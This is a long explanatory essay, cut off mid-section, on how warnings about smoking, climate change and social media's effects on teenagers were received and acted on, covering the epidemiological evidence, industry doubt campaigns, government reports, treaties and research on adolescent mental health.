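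In the London figures, 647 of the men with lung cancer had smoked and 2 had not, while 622 of the controls had smoked and 27 had not. Dividing 647/2 by 622/27 gives an estimate that smokers were roughly 14 times as likely as nonsmokers to get the disease. The estimate is rough because only two nonsmokers had cancer, but a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Researchers did not yet know how to calculate and interpret this ratio. Thun thinks that if they had, they would have seen that the risk was too high to dismiss as bias.

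### Why the studies left room for doubt

A case-control study starts with people who are already ill and depends on what they remember. Interviewers can also distort the answers, and in London they nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill checked for this bias by looking at 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers were biased, these patients should have looked like heavy smokers too, but their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

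Other doubts were harder to remove. One was that something else might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Doll and Hill could not imagine anything that would make people take up smoking and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later, but the statistician Ronald Fisher later proposed an inherited tendency to both. Fisher also emphasized an odd result in the London data, that lung cancer patients reported inhaling slightly less often than the controls. Nor did anyone know which substance in the smoke was responsible. Doll and Hill could suggest only arsenic, which they thought might have come from insecticides sprayed on the tobacco crop.

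Even so, they concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in causing lung cancer. Doll was surprised at how reluctant doctors and scientists were to accept this. Most of them smoked, and the method was unfamiliar. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* had hesitated to publish a smaller study of the same kind until it received the study with Graham's name on it.

Researchers next ran cohort studies, in which they recorded how much people without the disease smoked and then tracked who developed it. Because smoking was recorded first, a later diagnosis could not distort people's memory of it. Doll and Hill enrolled 40,701 British doctors, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*. The American Cancer Society followed about 180,000 older men and announced in June 1954 that heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of nonsmokers. Wynder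 and Graham had meanwhile painted tobacco tar on the skin of mice, and about half of the animals developed tumours.

By 1959 a group of leading scientists had reviewed each objection, including Fisher's. The Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) quotes their conclusion that people would generally have regarded the same evidence as "beyond dispute" if it had been about a new product with no addicted users and no large industry skilled in persuasion. Because cigarettes were already entrenched, people found them hard to give up and also demanded more proof of harm.

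### The organised doubt campaign

In December 1953 the heads of the major American tobacco companies met to plan a joint response, with advice from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. The companies said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research.

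The tobacco companies did fund research, through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Some of it was respectable, but the companies intended much of it to draw attention to other possible causes of disease. Funding it also let them say that scientists were still investigating. The committee's first scientific head, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known cancer researcher who kept insisting that statistics alone could not prove a cause. He said scientists must first explain exactly how smoke produced a tumour. No one could do that yet, so the companies could keep presenting the question as open.

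The companies sold filtered cigarettes to smokers who were still worried. About 1 percent of American cigarettes had filters in 1950, and about half did by 1960. One brand's filter contained asbestos. Filtered and, later, "light" cigarettes seemed like safer substitutes, but smokers tended to make up for the lost nicotine by puffing harder or more often. Health officials encouraged the mistake. A 1968 government pamphlet called "If You Must Smoke..." advised people to choose brands with less tar.

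We know about the planning because a leak in 1994 and a series of lawsuits put millions of pages of the companies' own papers into public archives. In a 1969 memo, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

The best-known account of such campaigns, *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is based on these papers. They argue that the companies only had to keep the scientific debate going, not win it, and that journalists helped by giving both sides equal space. They also follow a few eminent scientists from one dispute to the next. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, directed a large research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and later disputed the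 evidence on global warming, as fossil-fuel companies did. Oreskes and Conway think these scientists mainly wanted to defend free markets against regulation. The papers are excellent evidence of what the companies intended, but they don't show how many people kept smoking as a result.

When the government surveyed smokers in 1966, more than six in ten accepted the industry's argument that nobody had proved the link with cancer because the evidence was "only based on statistics". Well over half thought that most people would not be convinced until the industry admitted the danger. Advertising money also affected press coverage. Researchers found that magazines with an average amount of cigarette advertising were 38 percent less likely to cover smoking and health than magazines that carried none.

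However, smokers had their own reasons to doubt. In a 1956 study, acceptance of the evidence rose with education among nonsmokers but fell with education among smokers. The campaign also cannot explain why doctors received the studies coldly between 1950 and 1953, because it had not started yet. It probably prolonged a disbelief that was already common.

### How the public responded

The public reacted to the warnings before legislators did, but the reaction was brief. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton", and reports of the mouse and cohort studies soon followed. Cigarette consumption fell in 1953 and 1954, the only years it did so between 1950 and 1963. Smith (2008), in *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*, puts the 1954 drop at 6 percent. Sales then recovered and reached new records.

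Many Americans had heard the warning but were not convinced. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 83 percent had recently heard or read that cigarettes might cause lung cancer, but only 41 percent thought they did. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, the share who believed that smoking causes cancer rose from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968.

People may have been less firmly convinced than that rise suggests. In a 1966 Harris poll, only 40 percent called smoking a major cause of lung cancer, 27 percent called it a minor cause, and the rest were unsure. The combined 67 percent who saw smoking as some kind of cause is close to the result of the other poll, but people who think a danger is minor have little reason to quit.

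Doctors responded to the warnings much faster. The share of American doctors who smoked fell from about 60 percent in 1949 to about 30 percent by 1964. They could read the studies themselves, and many had watched patients die of smoking-related disease.

### The 1964 report

In 1957 Surgeon General Leroy Burney, the head of the US Public Health Service, said that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer. He published his statements in medical journals and sent them to state health officers, but few other people noticed. In 1961 four health organisations asked President Kennedy for a national commission on smoking. The administration agreed a year later, after doctors in Britain had published their own report.

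Burney's successor, Luther Terry, chose ten committee members who would be hard to dismiss as enthusiasts, as doctors had dismissed Ochsner. Anyone who had taken a public position on smoking was ineligible, and medical associations, federal agencies and the tobacco industry's lobbying group could all strike names from the list. The committee reviewed about 7,000 scientific articles. To judge whether smoking caused each disease, it asked, among other things, how strong the link was, whether different studies agreed, and whether the smoking came before the disease.

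Terry released the report on 11 January 1964, choosing a Saturday to avoid disturbing the stock market and to get into the Sunday papers. The committee concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and that average smokers had nine to ten times the risk of nonsmokers. It made an important mistake in calling smoking a habit rather than an addiction.

LeMaistre and Shopland, who both worked on the 1964 Surgeon General's report, estimate in their book that cigarette consumption fell 15 percent in the three months after its release, but only 5 percent for the whole year. Consumption never returned to its 1963 peak of 4,345 cigarettes per adult. The committee had done no new research, and earlier reviewers had reached the same main conclusion, so the report's effect seems to have come from its credible procedure and the publicity around it.

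### From a weak label to a world treaty

The committee called for "appropriate remedial action" but did not say what that should be. In Kingdon's terms, officials had recognised a problem but had no proposal ready. They also doubted that they should do much. Anthony Celebrezze, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, had said in 1962 that it was not the federal government's role "to tell citizens to stop smoking".

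In 1965, after a lag of 15 years, Congress passed the first binding rule, which required packets to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The word "may" made the warning much weaker than the committee's conclusion. The law also protected the industry by stopping the Federal Trade Commission from regulating cigarette advertising for four years. Observers at the time saw this protection as the reason the companies accepted the label.

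A young lawyer, John Banzhaf, had more effect on smoking. In 1967 he persuaded the Federal Communications Commission that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give time to the case against smoking. The three big networks broadcast 1,300 antismoking messages in 1968, and consumption fell from 4,197 cigarettes per adult in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. This apparently stronger rule also ended the free antismoking messages, and consumption rose again for a while. The cigarette companies moved their advertising money into magazines, billboards and sport.

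Rules that made smoking difficult or expensive came much later. Campaigners began arguing for nonsmokers' rights in the 1970s, and in the 1980s researchers showed that secondhand smoke could cause lung cancer. States and cities could then justify restrictions as protecting waiters and office workers, rather than protecting smokers from themselves. Congress doubled the federal cigarette tax in 1983, and many states raised theirs. Countries adopted a global treaty on tobacco control in 2003, 53 years after the first large studies.

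In *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths* (2014), the biostatistician Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated how many early deaths these efforts had prevented in the United States. They reconstructed how many people born in each period had started and quit smoking, then modelled how many would have done so if the trends from before 1964 had continued. They calculated the deaths in each case from the death rates of smokers, former smokers and people who never smoked, then compared the two. They estimated that about 8 million early deaths were prevented between 1964 and 2012, and that smoking killed 17.6 million people in the same period, as Fred Hutch reported in *8 million lives saved over 50 years by quitting smoking* (2014).

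Most of the benefit of tobacco control came late. Holford told The Christian Science Monitor (*Antismoking crusade has saved 8 million lives in 50 years, study says*) that it prevented only 11 percent of smoking deaths in the first decade but close to half by 2012. The total of 8 million lives saved depends on a guess about how much people would have smoked without tobacco control. It also combines the effects of news, taxes, lawsuits and smoking bans, so we cannot say what share belongs to the 1964 report, let alone to the studies of 1950.

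### Was it deceit or reluctance?

Historians such as Allan Brandt and Robert Proctor blame much of the long delay on the companies' deceit. Berridge (2007), in *Medicine and the Public*, gives a different picture of Britain, where the government had paid for Doll and Hill's research. Scientists still disputed the evidence in the early 1950s, and air pollution was a plausible rival explanation. Tobacco taxes brought in a lot of money, and the industry had been a valued partner of the government since the war. Politicians also wondered whether they had the right to tell people to give up a popular habit that might harm them many years later, and how many votes they would lose by doing so.

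Doctors hesitated too. In 1956 a colleague asked Lord Brain, the president of the Royal College of Physicians, to issue a statement on smoking. Brain replied that doctors already knew the facts and doubted that advising the public was "a function of the College". The College changed its mind under his successor and published a report on smoking in 1962, two years before the American one.

The dates support much of Berridge's account and show that officials were not waiting for more evidence. In June 1957 health officials in both countries publicly accepted that smoking causes lung cancer. The British government then did little more than encourage local authorities to run education campaigns. It did not ban cigarette advertisements on television until 1965, and health warnings did not appear on packets until 1971.

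But the companies contributed to governments' reluctance. A minister risks fewer votes by restricting smoking if most smokers believe it is dangerous, and the doubt campaign made them less likely to believe it. In Washington, the industry also helped write a weak law. Honest uncertainty probably explains most of the inaction before 1957. After that, money and respect for private choice held governments back, and the companies worked to prolong the delay.

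### Would a louder warning in 1950 have worked?

A louder warning would probably have reduced smoking for a while. Sales fell after the bad publicity of 1953, after the 1964 report, and for several years while antismoking messages were on television every week. Even a temporary drop would have helped, since some people quit for good.

A louder warning is much less likely to have produced a law. In 1950 there were no large cohort studies, most doctors smoked, and the editors of a leading medical journal were wary of the method. A scientist who cited hospital interviews to demand a ban would have risked getting a reputation like Ochsner's. The tobacco companies would also have had reason to start their campaign sooner.

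The better opportunity came in the late 1950s. By 1959 scientists had the cohort studies, the animal experiments and answers to the main objections, which made up most of the evidence Terry's committee relied on. A similar committee appointed in 1957, when Burney made his first statement, could have reported about five years before Terry's did. But Burney told Congress that year that the government should not go "all out on a campaign". The delay mattered because smoking went on to kill 17.6 million Americans in the next half-century.

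### Bans for the next generation

Governments are now trying to end cigarette sales without banning them for people who already smoke legally. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the WHO's *the Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law*. It bans shops from selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The legal age will therefore rise by one year every year from January 2027, as the Faculty of Public Health explains in *FPH welcomes the Tobacco and Vapes Act receiving Royal Assent*. The Maldives passed a similar law in May 2025, according to the University of Bath's *Tobacco control researchers welcome the landmark Tobacco and Vapes Act*.

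The law's design avoids the problem that defeated earlier campaigners. Adult smokers can keep buying cigarettes, and tobacco companies and the treasury lose their income over decades. Most of the people the law restricts are too young to vote or to have started smoking.

A government's need for tobacco tax revenue can still defeat such a law. New Zealand passed a generational ban in 2022, but a new government repealed it in early 2024, before it had stopped any sales. The incoming ministers had been counting on the tobacco tax to help pay for tax cuts.

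## What did decades of climate warnings change?

In 1965, scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson that burning fossil fuels might change the climate. The first national carbon tax came 25 years later, and global emissions are still close to their record high. Governments can replace the revenue from tobacco taxes if people stop smoking, but no industrial country in 1965 could have kept its power stations, factories and cars running without fossil fuels.

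### What scientists told three administrations

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through to the ground but absorbs some of the heat the ground gives off, so adding more of it to the air warms the surface. In *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), the President's Science Advisory Committee included an appendix on this problem by five scientists under the oceanographer Roger Revelle. They compared fuel records with new measurements from Hawaii and the South Pole and found that about half of the carbon dioxide from fuel was staying in the air. They projected that by 2000 the air would contain 14 percent more carbon dioxide than in the nineteenth century if people kept burning fuel at the 1959 rate, and 30 percent more if fuel use kept growing by 5 percent a year.

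Revelle's group estimated that carbon dioxide would rise by 25 percent, which it calculated could warm the surface by 0.6 to 4°C. The range was wide because warmer air can hold more water vapour, which also traps heat, and nobody knew how much the vapour would increase. The group admitted it could not usefully predict the effects on climate.

Physics Today (2015) calls the appendix the first official warning about climate from scientists to policymakers, but the appendix did not ask anyone to burn less fuel. Revelle's group wanted decades of further measurements, and suggested studying whether scattering reflective particles on the ocean, at about $500 million a year, could cool the planet. According to Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, the main report did propose taxes on polluters, but as a general remedy for pollution. Frederick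 Seitz, who later disputed the evidence on warming, served on the full committee.

In 1979 President Jimmy Carter's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences how reliable such predictions were. Nine scientists led by Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met for five days at Woods Hole. They estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would most probably warm the world by about 3°C, "with a probable error of 1.5" (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019)). They also expected the oceans to absorb heat and delay the visible warming. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, warned in the foreword to the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Collingridge described the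 same dilemma a year later.

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, gave the most famous climate warning on 23 June 1988, when he testified to a U.S. Senate committee during a severe drought and heat wave. He said the world was warmer than at any time since measurements began, the greenhouse effect was very probably the cause, and it was already making heat waves more likely. The world was then about 0.4°C warmer than its 1950 to 1980 average. Hansen estimated the probability of that much warming happening by chance at about 1 percent, so he claimed "99 percent confidence" that it was not chance (U.S. Senate, 1988).

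Ruling out chance does not prove that greenhouse gases caused the warming, so Hansen also argued that its size and pattern fitted the theory. Many climate scientists still thought he was claiming more than the evidence supported. Hansen also said that the greenhouse effect could not be blamed for the current drought, as the Associated Press (2018) reported at the time, but many people came away believing that it could.

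### How the forecasts turned out

The Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015) praises the 1965 forecast because carbon dioxide rose 15.5 percent by 2000, within the forecast range of 14 to 30 percent. That comparison starts in 1965, but Revelle's group measured from the nineteenth century. Measured that way, carbon dioxide rose about 29 percent, near the top of the range. The world had warmed by roughly 0.8°C, near the bottom of the group's range for warming.

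Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, which Charney estimated at 3°C. The concentration rose by about 22 percent between 1979 and 2019, or 0.29 of a doubling, so his estimate implies about 0.9°C of eventual warming. The world warmed by about 0.7°C over those forty years, and the oceans had not finished warming in response. The comparison is rough, because other gases added warmth and some air pollution reduced it. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, still gave 3°C as its best estimate.

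Hansen had presented three scenarios, ranging from business as usual (A) to drastic cuts in emissions (C). The meteorologist Bob Henson, quoted in Common Dreams (2018), judged that warming over the next thirty years was close to the middle projection. According to Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?*, Hansen's projections ran slightly too warm, and the climatologist Patrick Michaels called them a failure after erasing scenarios B and C from the graph, leaving only A, the furthest from actual emissions.

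A climate forecast can be wrong because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the forecaster assumed. To separate the two, *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2019) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the later warming, and 14 did after correcting for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. For example, methane and CFCs grew less than Hansen's middle scenario assumed, partly because the Montreal Protocol cut CFCs.

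### What Exxon's scientists knew

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes similarly checked global warming projections that scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections accurately predicted later warming, depending on the test. On average, they implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade.

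The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 100 percent means a perfect forecast and zero means one no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 72 percent, while those Hansen presented in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. The company's scientists also correctly expected that people would first detect human-caused warming around 2000.

For years, ExxonMobil publicly emphasised doubt about climate models, as the tobacco companies had done about the link between smoking and lung cancer. ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it misled people. The study is strong evidence that the company's public doubts did not reflect its own scientists' work, but weaker evidence that secrecy delayed action. Many of the projections came from outside models or appeared in scientific journals, and governments had Charney's estimate by 1979.

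### Early for the harm, late for the fuel

The 1965 warning came decades before the worst harm and well before anyone could see a clear trend, so politicians who wanted to see damage before acting could not yet see any. Revelle's group noted that the world had cooled by about 0.1°C between 1940 and 1960, even as carbon dioxide rose.

But the warning came very late, when fossil fuels were already in wide use. According to the same appendix, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were almost 25 times as high in 1962 as in the mid-1860s. These fuels supplied more than 90 percent of the world's commercial energy. Towns had grown up around cars, and a new coal-fired power station could run for forty years.

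Nobody could have given a well-founded warning while fossil fuels were still easy to give up. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide could warm the world, but coal already powered the industrial countries by then, and he thought a warmer climate would be pleasant.

### Could governments have acted in the 1980s?

The journalist Nathaniel Rich argues in *Losing Earth* that the decade from 1979 to 1989 was the best chance to stop climate change. The work filled an issue of the New York Times Magazine in 2018 and became a book in 2019. In that decade, scientists agreed on the main points, some Republicans wanted action, and the oil industry had not yet organised its main campaign to cast doubt on the science. Rich says almost nothing stood in the way "except ourselves", and partly blames a human tendency to discount the distant future.

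In November 1989, ministers from more than sixty countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands and discussed a proposal for industrial countries to freeze their emissions by 2000. The United States opposed a binding commitment, with support from Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, and the ministers dropped it. John Sununu, President George H. W. Bush's chief of staff, distrusted the climate models and had pressed for that result.

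Critics objected that Rich put too little blame on the people responsible. Naomi Klein, writing in The Intercept, blamed the free-market politics of the time, which made governments reluctant to regulate industry just as the science became clear. Robinson Meyer argued in The Atlantic that Rich underestimated the fossil-fuel industry and the Republican opposition. Officials in the Reagan administration had tried to cut climate research in the early 1980s.

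The policies of the period also count against Rich. The Energy Security Act of 1980 called for a full study of carbon dioxide, but it also created a corporation to subsidise liquid fuels made from coal and shale, which release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. When the Academy delivered the study in 1983, it advised more research and no immediate move away from fossil fuels. Hansen's testimony changed the politics for a time, but Congress passed no limit on emissions. According to Craig (2008), several members of Congress sponsored bills on carbon dioxide within weeks, and Bush, then a presidential candidate, promised to mobilise other countries.

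Rich is right that a freeze was close at Noordwijk, and one determined American president could probably have secured it, but it would not have solved the problem. Most of the growth in emissions since 1990 has come from countries such as China and India, which the proposal did not bind. Solar power was far too expensive to replace coal. Nuclear power could replace it for making electricity, and France had switched most of its electricity supply to nuclear in about fifteen years, but the 1986 Chernobyl accident had turned many voters against it. An agreement in 1989 would more likely have slowed the growth of emissions and given governments a framework to strengthen, as the Vienna Convention did for CFCs.

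### What the treaties required

The table shows the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in the years countries adopted the three main climate agreements. The rounded figures come from the Global Carbon Project, and the figure for 2025 is about 38 billion tonnes.

| Agreement | What countries had to do | What they could miss without a penalty | Emissions that year (billion tonnes) |
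|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention, 1992 | Count and report emissions | The aim of returning industrial countries' emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 | 23 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrial countries: meet fixed limits for 2008–12, on average about 5 percent below 1990 | Developing countries had no limits | 24 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Submit a new plan every five years and report on progress | The targets in the plans | 35 |

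Only Kyoto had anything like a penalty. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, in the next period. But countries could easily avoid this by staying out or leaving. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit. The countries that stayed in met their targets, some by buying credits from others. Much of the overall reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former communist countries, which began before the Kyoto talks.

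National laws have been stricter. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, 25 years after the report to Johnson and 11 years after Charney's. Since 2005 the European Union has limited emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and it fines companies for every tonne they emit without a permit. Those emissions had fallen by about half by 2024, though cheaper renewable power and slow economic growth also contributed.

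Global greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). At the first rate, emissions rose by about half in 25 years, during which countries adopted all three agreements. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints a UN summary, reports that 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes over the past decade, while another 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

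Emissions might have risen faster without climate laws, so their rise does not prove that the laws had no effect. In 2022 the IPCC cited an estimate that the laws had prevented about 5.9 billion tonnes of emissions in 2016, roughly a tenth of the world total. Any such figure depends on a guess about what emissions would have been without the laws.

### Institutions and cheap solar power

The early warnings did more to start research than to cut emissions. Scientists continued the measurements in Hawaii that Revelle's group had wanted to extend, and these became the best-known record of rising carbon dioxide. Soon after Charney's report, an international meeting at Villach, Austria, drafted a plan for coordinated research, according to the National Academies. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the IPCC in November 1988. They had begun planning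 it in 1987, so Hansen's testimony cannot have been its origin. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, led directly to negotiations on the 1992 convention. In the United States, a 1990 law required regular national assessments of climate change, and federal spending on the subject soon passed a billion dollars a year.

Climate warnings were not the main reason for early work on solar power. Engineers developed solar cells for satellites, and governments paid for research after the oil crisis of 1973 to reduce their dependence on imported oil. Climate became a more important motive in the 1990s, when Japan subsidised solar roofs and Germany began requiring grid companies to buy renewable power. In 2000 Germany guaranteed generous prices for twenty years, partly to protect the climate and partly to replace nuclear power. Chinese manufacturers then built large factories to meet the demand.

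The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total capacity ever installed has doubled. Panels cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, and about 30 cents in 2023. Early subsidies lowered the price by increasing installations, so later governments could ask for clean power without making voters pay much more for it. UNEP finds that solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than in even the most optimistic forecasts. This may be the most important result of the warnings, though the oil crisis and Chinese industrial policy also contributed.

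### How much warming to expect now

When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN estimated that warming would reach 3 to 3.5°C by the end of this century. According to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), the estimate under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to at most 2.8°C in 2025, partly because of changes in method. The newest report, published in October 2026, again gives 2.8°C.

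If countries carried out all their pledges, warming would still reach 2.6°C, up from the 2.3 to 2.5°C projected in the previous year's report. Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026) attributes the higher estimate to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent analysis, projects 2.7°C under current policies and finds that climate action has essentially stalled for five years.

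In Paris, governments promised to try to limit warming to 1.5°C. UNEP declared in September 2026 that no realistic path to that goal remained. According to Health Policy Watch, the world could emit only another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2026 onwards and stay below the limit. At the current rate of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, it will emit that much in a little over three years.

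### Do people stop listening?

Some campaigners fear that a missed target will make people give up. Climate Analytics made this complaint about UNEP's September report in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026). In 2019, Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues warned in *Nature Climate Change* that setting deadlines could cause a cry-wolf effect. After the IPCC described in 2018 what limiting warming to 1.5°C would require by 2030, campaigners often said that the world had twelve years left. The IPCC had not predicted a sudden disaster in 2030, but people who remember the slogan may feel misled if none occurs.

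Americans' worry about global warming has both fallen and risen during decades of warnings. In Gallup's surveys, 35 percent worried a great deal in 1989, 25 percent in 2011 and 45 percent in 2017. The recovery after 2011 is evidence against the idea that repeated warnings simply wear people out. Robert Brulle and colleagues examined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 to find out why concern rose and fell. They found that statements by leading politicians and the state of the economy mattered a lot, while new scientific information had little effect on the general public.

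Experiments suggest that frightening messages encourage some kinds of climate action and discourage others. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries, and published the results in 2024. Reading alarming facts about climate change made people more willing to share information on social media than any other intervention did, but it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that earned money for planting trees. The experiment measured the effect of only one exposure, so we can't use it to judge the effect of thirty years of alarm. We also don't know yet how people will respond to missing the 1.5°C target, because UNEP announced the miss only three months ago.

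### Rules that a new government can undo

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, for the second time. Eos reported that the withdrawal was expected to cancel about 0.1°C of projected progress. The agreement imposes no penalty for leaving.

The following month, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rescinded its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the EPA could regulate these gases as air pollutants, but the agency first had to decide whether they were dangerous. Once it decided they were, the law required it to limit emissions from new cars, and the finding also supported later rules for power stations. Without the finding, those rules lose their main legal basis.

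Opponents filed the first lawsuit within a week. Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, reports in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that dozens of other parties joined, but the appeals court in Washington did not set a date for the main arguments. In July about twenty states, several cities and environmental groups asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. They said the EPA had based its final decision on a new analysis that the public had no chance to examine. Menton suspects them of trying to delay the case until a Democratic president could take office in 2029. In October judges on the same court questioned how the EPA had postponed limits on methane from oil and gas wells, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

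Other countries could also repeal their climate laws. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set a legally binding emissions target for 2050 and passed with support from all the main parties. In October 2025 the Conservative Party, which had voted for the act, promised to repeal it.

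## What happens when warnings come after a product has spread, as with social media?

Social media became entrenched in about ten years, whereas fossil fuels took more than a century. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006, and by 2012 about four in five American teenagers who went online used a social networking site. The best-known warnings about teenagers' mental health came later, from the psychologist Jean Twenge in 2017, leaked Facebook documents in 2021, the US Surgeon General in 2023 and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in 2024. Even so, Australia introduced a minimum age of 16 in December 2025, and other governments soon followed, even though researchers disagree about how much harm the platforms do.

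### The warnings before 2017

Some people had warned much earlier, but mostly about other dangers. In 2006 American politicians feared that strangers would use MySpace, then the most popular social network, to find and abuse children. The House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries block such sites, but the Senate did not pass the bill. A task force that reported to state attorneys general in early 2009 concluded that children were more likely to be bullied by other children than abused by strangers.

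The first warnings that social media could harm mental health had little evidence behind them. In 2009 the British neuroscientist Susan Greenfield suggested that social networks might be changing children's brains, and other scientists complained that she had no data. The American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in 2011. Researchers in Wisconsin then studied 190 students and found no link between time on social networks and depression.

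Most teenagers were already using social media by 2017, when Twenge asked in The Atlantic whether smartphones had destroyed a generation. Critics could compare her article to old scares about comics, television and video games. Most figures in the table come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation.

| Warning | American teenagers' use at about that time | Early response |
|---|---|---|
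| Predators on MySpace, 2006 | 55% of those online used a social network | A House vote, but no law |
| "Facebook depression", 2011 | 80% of those online used one | Dispute among researchers |
| Twenge's article, 2017 | 72% used Instagram and 69% Snapchat | Public debate, but no federal law |
| Facebook documents, 2021 | 67% used TikTok and 62% Instagram | Hearings and lawsuits |
| Surgeon General's advisory, 2023 | Up to 95% used some platform | More state laws and lawsuits |
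| Haidt's book, 2024 | 46% were online "almost constantly" | Age limits and school phone bans |

### The Facebook documents

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal research that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before leaving. One slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The slide overstated the finding, because the researchers had asked girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and 32 percent of them said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the survey had covered twelve problems, and that on the other eleven, more of the girls with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

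Teenagers' opinions about what makes them unhappy are weak evidence of the cause, so the documents did much more to damage Facebook's credibility than to prove harm. Six months earlier, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. Senators compared the company to the tobacco industry, whose internal documents had shown what its executives knew. Within two weeks of the first stories, Facebook paused its plan for an Instagram for children under 13, and within months families began suing the platforms.

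### Why the evidence is hard to read

The share of American high-school girls who reported in a government survey that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 57 percent in 2021, during the pandemic. Teenagers acquired smartphones over the same decade, but American doctors also began screening girls for depression more often, and hospitals changed how they recorded self-harm. Both of these changes raised the official counts of illness, though they can't explain girls' answers to an anonymous questionnaire.

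Collingridge expected evidence to improve as a technology spreads. With social media it did in some ways, because researchers could survey hundreds of thousands of users, but they also lost their comparison group. A teenager who avoids social media when nearly everyone else uses it is unusual, and may be lonelier or have stricter parents. Unhappiness may also lead teenagers to go online more. Researchers have tried three main ways around these problems.

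In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford analysed survey answers from 355,358 American and British teenagers. Researchers can define "technology use" and "well-being" in thousands of reasonable ways, and can get almost any result by choosing among them, so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis across these definitions and looked at the full range of results. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in well-being, and its link with well-being was only slightly more negative than that of eating potatoes.

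Twenge and Haidt objected that this lumped social media with television, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at about 0.15 to 0.20, which would explain 2 to 4 percent of the differences between girls. A correlation that small can accompany a doubling of risk. Suppose half of all girls are heavy users, and 20 percent of heavy users are depressed, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Heavy use would then explain only about 2 percent of the differences in depression. But a survey of this kind cannot show whether social media caused the depression.

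Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in stages before opening to the public. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched the dates it reached 775 colleges to a long-running survey of students' health. At colleges that had just received Facebook, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores differ) relative to the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. They estimated that this was about a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

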